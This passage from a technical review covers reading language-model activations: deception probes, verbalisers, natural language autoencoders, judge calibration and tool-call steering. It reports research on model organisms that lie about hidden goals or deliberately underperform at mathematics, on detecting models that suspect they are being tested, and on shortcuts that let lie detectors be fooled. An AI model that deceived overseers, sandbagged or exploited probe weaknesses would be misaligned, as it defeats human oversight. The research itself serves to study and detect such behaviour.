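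*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a much larger gap between AUROC and detection. Its probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 18.9% of the agent runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% at a threshold that flagged 2%. The agent in this test was Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processed Gemini's transcripts. The result is evidence about what one model's activations contain when it reads another's work, not about Gemini's own activations.

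von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes detect in place of lies. They had three models answer factual questions while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected true answers from the same models in their ordinary role. In this dataset, the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly, and most earlier probes did well. The team then put both answers after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained with honest and dishonest instructions, as in Goldowsky-Dill's work, fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe reads the activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", and it fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

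Much of the trouble seems to come from probes responding to obedience instead of truth. In one test the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers supply either a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", or a wrong answer in the right one, "[11]". The probe trained on instructions had an AUROC of 0.170, which means it rated the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful in 83% of comparisons. The team then trained a linear probe on data that included orders to give wrong answers, so that obedience and truth no longer went together, and it scored 0.976 on the character test. But on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones yet scored 0.171 on the character test, so probes probably rely on other shortcuts that nobody has identified.

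These studies also differ on what a deception probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role, so a good probe should flag the flat-earther. Natarajan and colleagues count flags on harmless role-play as false positives. A developer has to choose between these definitions before any error rate means much.

Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies that a prompt requests. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw for researchers to study. One was trained to treat every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, where guessing gives 0.50. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill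 probe had a median score of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the model organisms. Their "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

The best evidence for deception probes comes from newer work by Hollinsworth and colleagues. They trained their probe on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, then tested it on models with hidden goals. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the text showed which model was lying. The probe, a small transformer that reads six layers, had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate. Topic and style cannot explain this result. An accidental difference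 between the two models is also an unlikely explanation, because the probe's training data contained no such denials.

However, the researchers got similar results without a probe by asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the logits for "yes" and "no". Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. A developer with access to token probabilities might therefore not need activations, although the comparison requires an extra question after each reply.

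The probe did worst, at 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Its score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and was wrongly labeled as one. This is hard to settle because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

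### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe gives one number for one property. A verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input, usually in place of a token, and describes it or answers questions about it. Its output is easy to read but hard to check, because language models can write plausible answers from very little information.

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) compared two verbalisers with an input-only baseline. The benchmark gives a model a subject, such as the United States, and the verbaliser has to name a related fact, such as the currency, from the model's activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better verbaliser was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model when given only the original text. On a second model, the baseline did better, 68% to 61%. Verbalisers can therefore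 pass this benchmark by recovering the input and answering from their own knowledge.

The researchers then trained a target model on facts about invented people, which the verbalisers could not have learned in their own training. Both verbalisers scored zero. They scored zero again in a follow-up with up to ten possible answers per question, even after the researchers had also trained one of them on the invented facts. A linear probe on the same activations got 25%, against 10% for guessing. The probe had the easier task, since it chose from a list while the verbalisers had to generate the answer. Still, its score shows that the activations contained information that the verbalisers did not output.

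Verbalisers seem to work better when they start as copies of the model they describe. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted where the activation pattern would appear in other text. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 49.7 out of 100, a much larger Llama model scored at most 33.8, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. A close relative, Llama 3 8B, scored 49.3, so the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from a model's special access to itself.

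### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, also start from copies of the model. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, and here the compressed form is a passage of English. A verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

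$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}\,/\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Untrained copies could not do this, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The team therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which raised the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor, while the reconstructor kept learning from those descriptions. Final scores were 0.6–0.8. The formula does not require a description to be true, or even readable, so the team relied on the initial summaries and an extra penalty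 term to keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

The two models could have developed a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions of the model's activations matched something that affects its output. At the end of a line of verse, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing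 "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, with a larger effect than a random vector had. These results support the claim that changing the activations changes the output, but they don't show how much the model relied on the same information when nobody intervened.

Some uses have no right answer to check against, such as detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested without saying so. To study this, researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model had written nothing about being tested. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from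 the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. The researchers treat these rates as useful only for comparisons; a rate of 20%, for example, does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

The team also reports that the descriptions contain many false details, and that further training didn't reduce them. One description of a text about Korean history included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser may also infer things that are not in the activation. A model given the full text would probably do well on the team's accuracy tests, so those tests don't show that the descriptions contain any information beyond the input. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000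 tokens.

A program that uses these descriptions has to parse generated text again. To count the descriptions that mentioned a suspected test, the team had another language model grade each one, and found the grading instructions hard to write. The grader had to count "This is a safety evaluation context" but not a remark that a question looked like an Indian chemistry exam. The final grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. That is accurate enough for research, but the program depends on a verbaliser that invents details and a grader that sometimes misreads the descriptions. For a property known in advance, a probe is simpler and needs far less computation.

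### When a correct prediction is enough

Many programs can use a readout that doesn't explain how the model produced its output. A filter for abusive messages only has to be right often enough, so it can still work if its probe detects a tone that nearly always accompanies abuse rather than the abuse itself. Cooney and colleagues make a similar point about auditing, where a lie detector could be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically.

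This reasoning holds as long as the inputs stay similar to the ones in the test. If what a probe detects matches the property its developer cares about in a share $p$ of cases, even a probe that detects it perfectly has an accuracy of $p$. For the sales-talk probe, $p$ is 0.9 as long as most lies are about cars. If the company starts using the model as a geography tutor, most lies will be about geography, and the probe will miss nearly all of them. Its scores will look normal, so the company would have to label a sample of current replies to discover the problem. Someone who learns what the probe responds to can also break the correlation on purpose by lying in plain language.

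A developer can reduce this risk without showing that the model uses the information. Von Klinski and colleagues did so by adding training examples in which obedience and truth conflicted. But this works only for correlations that someone has thought of. Evidence that the model uses the information would help with the rest, because a readout of something that affects the output is more likely to stay accurate when the topic or style changes.

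Some uses need more than prediction. A program that steers a model needs evidence that changing the activations has the intended effect, and the claim in a safety report that a model has no hidden goal is about the model itself. Cooney and colleagues give the example of being at least 95% confident that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. In June 2026, they judged that lie detectors were far from supporting such claims. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues published four months later are considerably better at ranking lies above honest denials. But their test kept only lies that were visible in the models' reasoning, and a model that hides its goals well might not reveal its lies there.

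## Reading judgements and confidence instead of parsing them

Developers often use a language model as a judge. They show it a question and two answers, and it replies "A" or "B". The verdicts help them compare models, choose between drafts and label training data. Researchers can compare parsed outputs with readouts unusually directly in this setting, because many public datasets have human labels for the better answer. They can score both the judge's written verdict and a probe on its activations against the same labels.

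### When the better answer looks worse

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) made this comparison with 50 open-weight judges. Their main test was the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more polished. They took each verdict from the logits for the permitted replies, so parsing errors don't affect the results. They also tested each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two results to cancel position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position.

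The averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Verdicts from a single order agreed 48.3% of the time, because position bias partly hid the judges' preference for long answers. On the easy part of LLMBar, the median judge was right 89% of the time.

The researchers then trained two probes on the same judges' activations. The lens probe applies the model's final step to the residual stream at every layer to get a provisional verdict from each, then learns one weight per layer. It was right 75.8% of the time. The residual-stream probe, which compresses the activations to 48 numbers and learns a weight for each, was right 84.6% of the time.

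Much of this gap could exist because the probes learned from their training labels, which the judges never saw, to prefer shorter answers. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. To check, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed from the activations everything that a regression could predict from nine surface features, such as length, position and formatting. The retrained residual-stream probe scored 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict 48.2%.

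The gap between probe and verdict is 39 points on the full benchmark and 20 to 23 points when length can't help, which is still large. But the controls cover only the features the researchers measured, and the study has no input-only baseline that uses the answers' full text.

### Predicting where a probe helps

LLMBar is an extreme case, and the researchers repeated the test on seven other benchmarks. The table shows the 50 judges' average accuracy in per cent.

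| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
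| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
| Mean | 66 | 57.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 72.1 |

The lens probe beat the single-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 12 points on average. Averaging the verdict over both orders gains about 5 of those points without any labels, which leaves the probe 7 points ahead. Most of that lead comes from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, the probe leads the order-averaged verdict by only 1.5 points on average.

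Mukherjee and Sitaram call the length-only column the surface-confound score. It is the accuracy, on held-out examples, of a classifier given only the answers' lengths. A developer can compute it from a small labelled sample before training any probe. Its rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over the single-order verdict is 0.90, and stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. The judges' average accuracy has a correlation of 0.21 with the gain. A second run gave similar results but used the same eight benchmarks, so the score still needs testing on new ones. The researchers suggest training a probe only when the score is above about 0.75, and rechecking that threshold in any new setting.

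A high score can reflect a problem with the labels as well as the judge. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats both probes, but it would be a poor judge because it fails when better answers no longer have a typical length. A probe trained on the same labels will share that weakness to the extent that it has also learned length.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also predicted that a probe would not help when a judge grades one answer at a time against a rubric, because the judge can't favour an answer for being longer than another or coming first. They tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages, and the probe did no better than the judges' own scores. However, neither the probe nor the judges' scores correlated meaningfully with the human scores (the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.02), and each set had only 80 human scores. The result fits their prediction, but it would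 look the same if these judges could not grade such answers.

### Where the verdict forms

To find out where in the network a judge's verdict is settled, the researchers used activation patching on 41 of the judges. At each of ten depths, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from the same comparison with the answers swapped. For the median judge, this first changed the verdict reliably 58% of the way through the network. Applying the model's own final step to the residual stream did not give the eventual verdict until 91%. Of the 39 judges with both measurements, 34 had verdicts that could be changed by patching at an earlier depth than they could be read this way. The depths are approximate because each judge had only 8 to 12 pairs of runs.

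The middle layers therefore seem to hold information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the model's final step can't yet decode. This is a practical reason to train a probe instead of reading logits from a middle layer. On the adversarial items, reading the logits directly gave the wrong verdict at every depth.

The biases can also be traced to specific parts of the model. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a single subspace of the residual stream eliminated the preference for longer answers. But the judges then agreed with people no more often than before, so removing a bias is not enough to improve the verdicts.

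None of this shows that a judge uses the information its probe detects. Judges whose verdicts could be changed at an earlier depth didn't gain more from a probe (correlation 0.06).

### The price in human labels

Unlike a verdict, a probe needs labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave several methods the same 256 human labels on four benchmarks, with six judges. The lens probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, 60.0% for order averaging, 58.1% for a majority vote over five samples, and 56.8% for the single-order verdict. The probe's advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, and on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena it was 1 to 5 points worse than the alternatives.

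A developer with 256 labels could also use them to train the judge itself. In a test with four judges and three benchmarks, LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model's weights, raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the probe. On a safety benchmark, the probe reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 59.2%, while LoRA increased it to 75.3%.

The probe did better against full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. With 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, the original model scored 70.0% on 590 held-out items, the fine-tuned model 65.9% and the probe 75.3%. Much of the fine-tuned model's drop came from safety questions, where the score fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. The researchers used default training settings and don't claim that a probe would beat well-tuned training.

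If accuracy is all that matters and the developer can retrain the judge, LoRA looks like the better use of a few hundred labels. The probe is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged for its other tasks. For the 24-billion-parameter judge, the probe's 41 learned numbers take up 164 bytes, while the fine-tuned copy takes up 94 gigabytes. However, the probe needs two passes per comparison, as order averaging does.

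Better judgements can also improve training data. The researchers labelled the same pairs of LLMBar answers by verdict, by probe and by hand, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The models scored 46.3%, 78.7% and 82.5% on a held-out test. On RewardBench 2, where the verdict labels were already good, the scores were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%.

### Verdicts that change with the order

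Averaging over both answer orders doubles the number of judgements. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), who also ran the argument-checking test, studied whether activations from the first judgement could predict whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. Their four judge models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, changed their verdicts on 31–50% of 534 pairs from JudgeBench. A change is a useful warning, because the first verdict was right on 60–69% of the stable pairs but on only 47–51% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

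The probe reads the activation just before the first verdict. Its AUROC for predicting a change ranged from 0.621 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 on Qwen3-8B. On every judge, this was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUROC of a classifier that combines the judge's stated confidence, the logit margin between the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the choice itself. That classifier scored 0.776 on Qwen3-8B, so most of the information for that judge was available without activations. On Llama it scored 0.508, close to chance. With no further training, the probes scored 0.685 to 0.853 on pairs from MT-Bench.

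The study does not measure how many judgements this would save. Suppose a program judges a pair in the second order only when the probe predicts a change. With a perfect probe, Qwen3-8B would need 733 judgements for the 534 pairs instead of 1,068, or 31% fewer. A real probe would either save less or miss some of the changes.

How much the order matters also depends on which model is the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three models on the same stream of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second, in both orders, 794 times. GPT-4o-mini did so 273 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68 times. A developer can measure this for any model, including those that return only text, by swapping the order of the answers in a sample of comparisons.

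### Knowing when to trust a verdict

Some programs keep the judge's verdict and only need to know how likely it is to be right, so that they can send doubtful cases to a person. The simplest method is to ask the judge for its confidence. That confidence is calibrated if verdicts given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the discrepancy. It sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

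$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$. Zero is perfect.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. The judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and the probe's input was the last token's activation. Training minimised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for one judge, Llama 70B. The probe's training data came from the first two datasets.

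| Dataset | Stated confidence | Vote of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe also needs about a tenth of the computation of ten samples. It did worse on RewardBench, where the cases are easy and the judges are usually right. Their high stated confidence happens to match their accuracy there, while the probe's confidence estimates are too low.

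A probe can have a low ECE and still be unable to pick out the wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 60 of 100 cases and a probe returns 0.6 every time. The probe's ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding which cases to send to a person. The Llama 70B results on JudgeBench are close to this. The probe roughly halved the ECE, but its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for the stated confidence. Across seven judges, the probe's AUROC on this benchmark ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

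When two signals rank cases equally well, rescaling the worse-calibrated one is an obvious alternative to a probe. Temperature scaling replaces a stated confidence $s$ with

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

where $T$ is a single number fitted on labelled cases. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such corrections on judges that had moved to a new kind of task. Temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, against 34% for a correction fitted on a different task. The correction cannot improve the ranking, since any strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged. Radharapu and colleagues compared a probe trained on thousands of labelled verdicts with stated confidence that nobody had rescaled, so their table probably overstates what the activations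 contribute.

A probe offers more when it ranks verdicts better. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, built a readout with a separate direction for each verdict. For verdict $c$, the direction is the difference between two average activations:

$$v_c = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{right}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{wrong})$$

The score for a new case is the cosine of the angle between its activation and the direction for its verdict. Each verdict has its own direction because judges make some mistakes more often than others. If a judge chooses "A" too readily, most wrong verdicts are "A", so a single direction for all verdicts would partly measure which letter the judge chose. On two judging tasks and two sizes of Qwen3, these scores had a higher AUROC than either the judge's stated confidence or its output probabilities.

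The adversarial part of LLMBar again gives the most extreme result. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the accuracy of decisions when a program keeps only the most confident ones, averaged over every cut-off. The probe scored 0.822 there, and the verdict's logit margin scored 0.431. The judges were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong. On JudgeBench, the margin scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.567 against 0.555.

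### Forecasts and their stated probabilities

Forecasting offers a similar test, with real events in place of human labels. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons, and then gives an answer with a probability. It was overconfident. Forecasts to which it gave a 93% probability came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% came true 44% of the time.

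A probe that read the model's activations late in its reasoning had an ECE of 0.044 on 3,020 forecasts, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe ranked the forecasts no better than the stated probabilities did. Rescaling the stated probabilities might have closed much of the gap in ECE.

The results were different for two general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded cases in which the model had written a probability in its reasoning. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe had a similar lead before such cases were excluded. But many of that model's reasoning texts contained a draft answer, and without those cases the lead was too small to distinguish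 from chance. The probe was much better calibrated than the stated probability on both models.

Sarfati and colleagues also ran a mathematics test that included rescaled confidence. On an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best signal from the output. They then trained a version of the model to state calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked answers better (0.929 to 0.865), but the rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 to 0.143).

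In another experiment, they removed one news article at a time, which moved the stated probability by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. This is evidence against relying on the reasoning text to explain a forecast. It is weaker evidence that a probe is needed, because a program could detect the change by parsing the stated probability.

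When a program needs text, developers can also correct the confidence a model states as it writes it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that later components in a system usually see only the generated text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers its written confidence to match. The program can still parse the text, but the method requires access to the model's activations.

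### When a cheaper repair is enough

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked judge models to grade single answers on a numerical scale. When they sampled ten grades for the same answer, even the steadiest judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better answer a higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same grade in another 42.5%.

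The remedy needs no labels. Instead of taking the grade the judge writes, the program averages all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \; p(i \mid \text{prompt})$$

With Phi-4, using the weighted grade instead of the written grade raised average accuracy on ten pairwise benchmarks from 74% to 80%. Probes did no better, at 79–80%. With Qwen3 14B, whose output probabilities were poorly calibrated, the weighted grade was right only 64% of the time, the written grade 74% and the probe 78%. Probes were worse at matching people's grades for single answers. Phi-4's written and weighted grades both had an average correlation of 0.59 with those grades, compared with 0.46–0.47 for its probes.

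Other repairs work on text alone. A judge that grades against a rubric may favour score options at certain places in the list, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes running it several times so that each score appears equally often in each place. To estimate confidence, *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) breaks the judge's written reasoning into separate checks and measures how well these support the verdict, without calling the model again. Across three benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and from 0.66 to 0.80 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. It also did better than the answer's token probabilities on three Qwen3.5 models, where those probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

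The choice depends on what is wrong with the output. Order averaging reduces position bias, weighted grades break ties, and rescaling corrects overconfidence if the ranking is sound. Activations are most likely to help when the ranking is bad, as when a judge favours longer answers or its output probabilities carry little information. Developers can check for this with labelled cases from their own task. Cases from other tasks are a poor substitute, since a probe trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2.

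A sample of 256 labelled comparisons is enough to reveal a gap as large as the one on LLMBar, where the lens probe beat the averaged verdict by 30 points. With that many comparisons, a measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The same sample could not reliably detect the probe's 1.5-point average advantage on the six less confounded benchmarks. A developer who sees a difference that small has no good reason to maintain a probe and can run the judge in both orders instead.

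## Tool choice and steering: reading and setting what an agent does next

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text, usually JSON, with the tool's name and arguments. A program parses the text and runs the tool. Parsing works well because the model chooses from a known list. But the program gets the choice only after the model has written it, and some calls, such as refunds, are hard to undo. Reading the model's activations could give the program the choice earlier, and a program that can also write to the activations could change it.

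### How tool vectors work

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried both on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each tool, they ran two or three example requests through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. The average of these activations is the tool vector. For tool $a$ with $n$ example requests,

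$$\bar{h}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_a^{(j)}$$

To predict which tool a new request needs, a program takes the activation $h$ at the same position and picks the tool vector with the highest cosine to it. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, the program adds a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

In the main tests, the researchers made this change once, in the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote the call as usual. Neither use requires training.

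Suppose activations had only two entries, and the tool vectors were (4, 1) for a weather tool and (1, 3) for an email tool. A request with the activation (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the weather vector and 0.600 with the email vector, so the program predicts the weather tool. The steering direction from weather to email is (1, 3) − (4, 1) = (−3, 2), which is multiplied by $\alpha$ and added to the activation. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, the activation becomes (2.1, 1.6), which is still closer to weather (0.92 against 0.83). With $\alpha$ = 0.7, it becomes (0.9, 2.4), which is closer to email (0.999 against 0.57).

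### Predicting the tool

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) pairs each request with a list of functions and a known right answer. On this benchmark, models trained to follow instructions named the right tool in their output more often than the readout identified it. The figures were 92% against 74% for Gemma 3 4B, 95% against 66% for Gemma 3 12B, and 90% against 53% for Llama 3.1 8B.

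Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, gave the opposite result. The base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the right name 3% of the time, while the nearest tool vector was right 75% of the time. This looks like the argument-checking case, where the activations contained an answer that the model didn't write. But a small sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector, was right 81% of the time when given only the request. The readout may therefore reflect what the request is about rather than what the model will do.

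MetaTool, a harder benchmark, offers ten similar tools for each request. The sentence encoder found the right tool 75% of the time. The readout found it 72% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, 77% on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% on Qwen 3 4B.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the readout contains anything about the model's own choice. They ran each MetaTool request twice, listing the same ten tools in a different order each time, and kept the requests where the model's answer changed. A predictor that sees only the request and the set of tools must make the same prediction both times, so its predictions will match the answer from the same run exactly as often as the answer from the other run.

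On Gemma 3 4B, the readout matched the same-order answer 172 times and the other-order answer 75 times, so it contained information about the choice that the request alone could not provide. The counts were 76 and 76 on Qwen 3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B they were 92 and 80, which did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Qwen's counts rose to 128 and 77 when the researchers read activations at a middle layer just after the opening of the call, but they tried this only after seeing the first results.

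The team also used the readout to override tool choices in a working agent, on 20 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools over many turns. At every call, the program compared the model's tool with the readout's, which was the one with the nearest tool vector. If they differed, the program substituted the readout's tool, unless that tool could not accept the call's arguments.

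| Model | Tasks completed normally | Tasks completed with the readout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 10 | 8 |

The changes range from −30 to +5 percentage points, and four of the five models did worse. The test has too few tasks for any of the changes to be statistically significant, but the results give developers no reason to replace a parsed tool call with this readout.

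### Flagging calls that may be wrong

A readout too inaccurate to choose the tool could still help detect mistakes. If a request is about equally close to two tool vectors, the model may be more likely to call the wrong tool. Wu and colleagues therefore treated a small gap between the two highest cosines as a warning. On BFCL, the gap detected wrong calls by three models with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. Computing it added less than 0.1 milliseconds to the 58 to 158 milliseconds these models needed to process the prompt.

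Most of that success came from how the benchmark supplied examples. Some tools had no spare example requests, so the researchers built those vectors from the tools' descriptions. On lists where only one tool had example requests, the gap was usually wide and the models almost never made a mistake. A flag for whether at least two tools on the list have example requests, which uses no information from the model, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Among lists with at least two such tools, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63. Each model made just 10 to 19 errors, so these figures are imprecise.

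MetaTool is a fairer test because every tool has example requests and each model made at least 250 errors. The table shows the AUROC of four warning signals on MetaTool.

| Signal | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between tool vectors, last layer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Gap between tool vectors, middle layer, after the call opens | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Margin between the first tokens of the two likeliest names | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
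| Gap between tool descriptions, from the text alone | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The researchers had planned to use the last-layer gap, but it does no better overall than the token margin, which needs only token probabilities. The middle-layer gap is clearly better than the token margin on Gemma and Qwen but not on Llama. The researchers chose the middle-layer gap after seeing other results, so this finding needs to be confirmed on new data.

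Wu and colleagues tried handling flagged calls by substituting the readout's choice. They did this for the 10% of BFCL calls with the smallest gaps, and Llama's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.5%, because the substitution corrected one call and spoiled 26. The readout's choice is least reliable on these calls, since a small gap means that choice is uncertain.

Holding flagged calls for review works better but also stops many correct ones. Holding the 30% of Gemma 3 4B's MetaTool calls with the smallest last-layer gaps would stop 56% of the wrong calls along with 140 correct ones. Passing the flagged calls to the larger Gemma 3 12B raised the number of correct calls from 711 to 736 out of 995. Flagging calls by token margin instead gave 740, so this cascade would not need activations. The larger model got 754 right when it handled every call.

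### Detecting missed and risky calls

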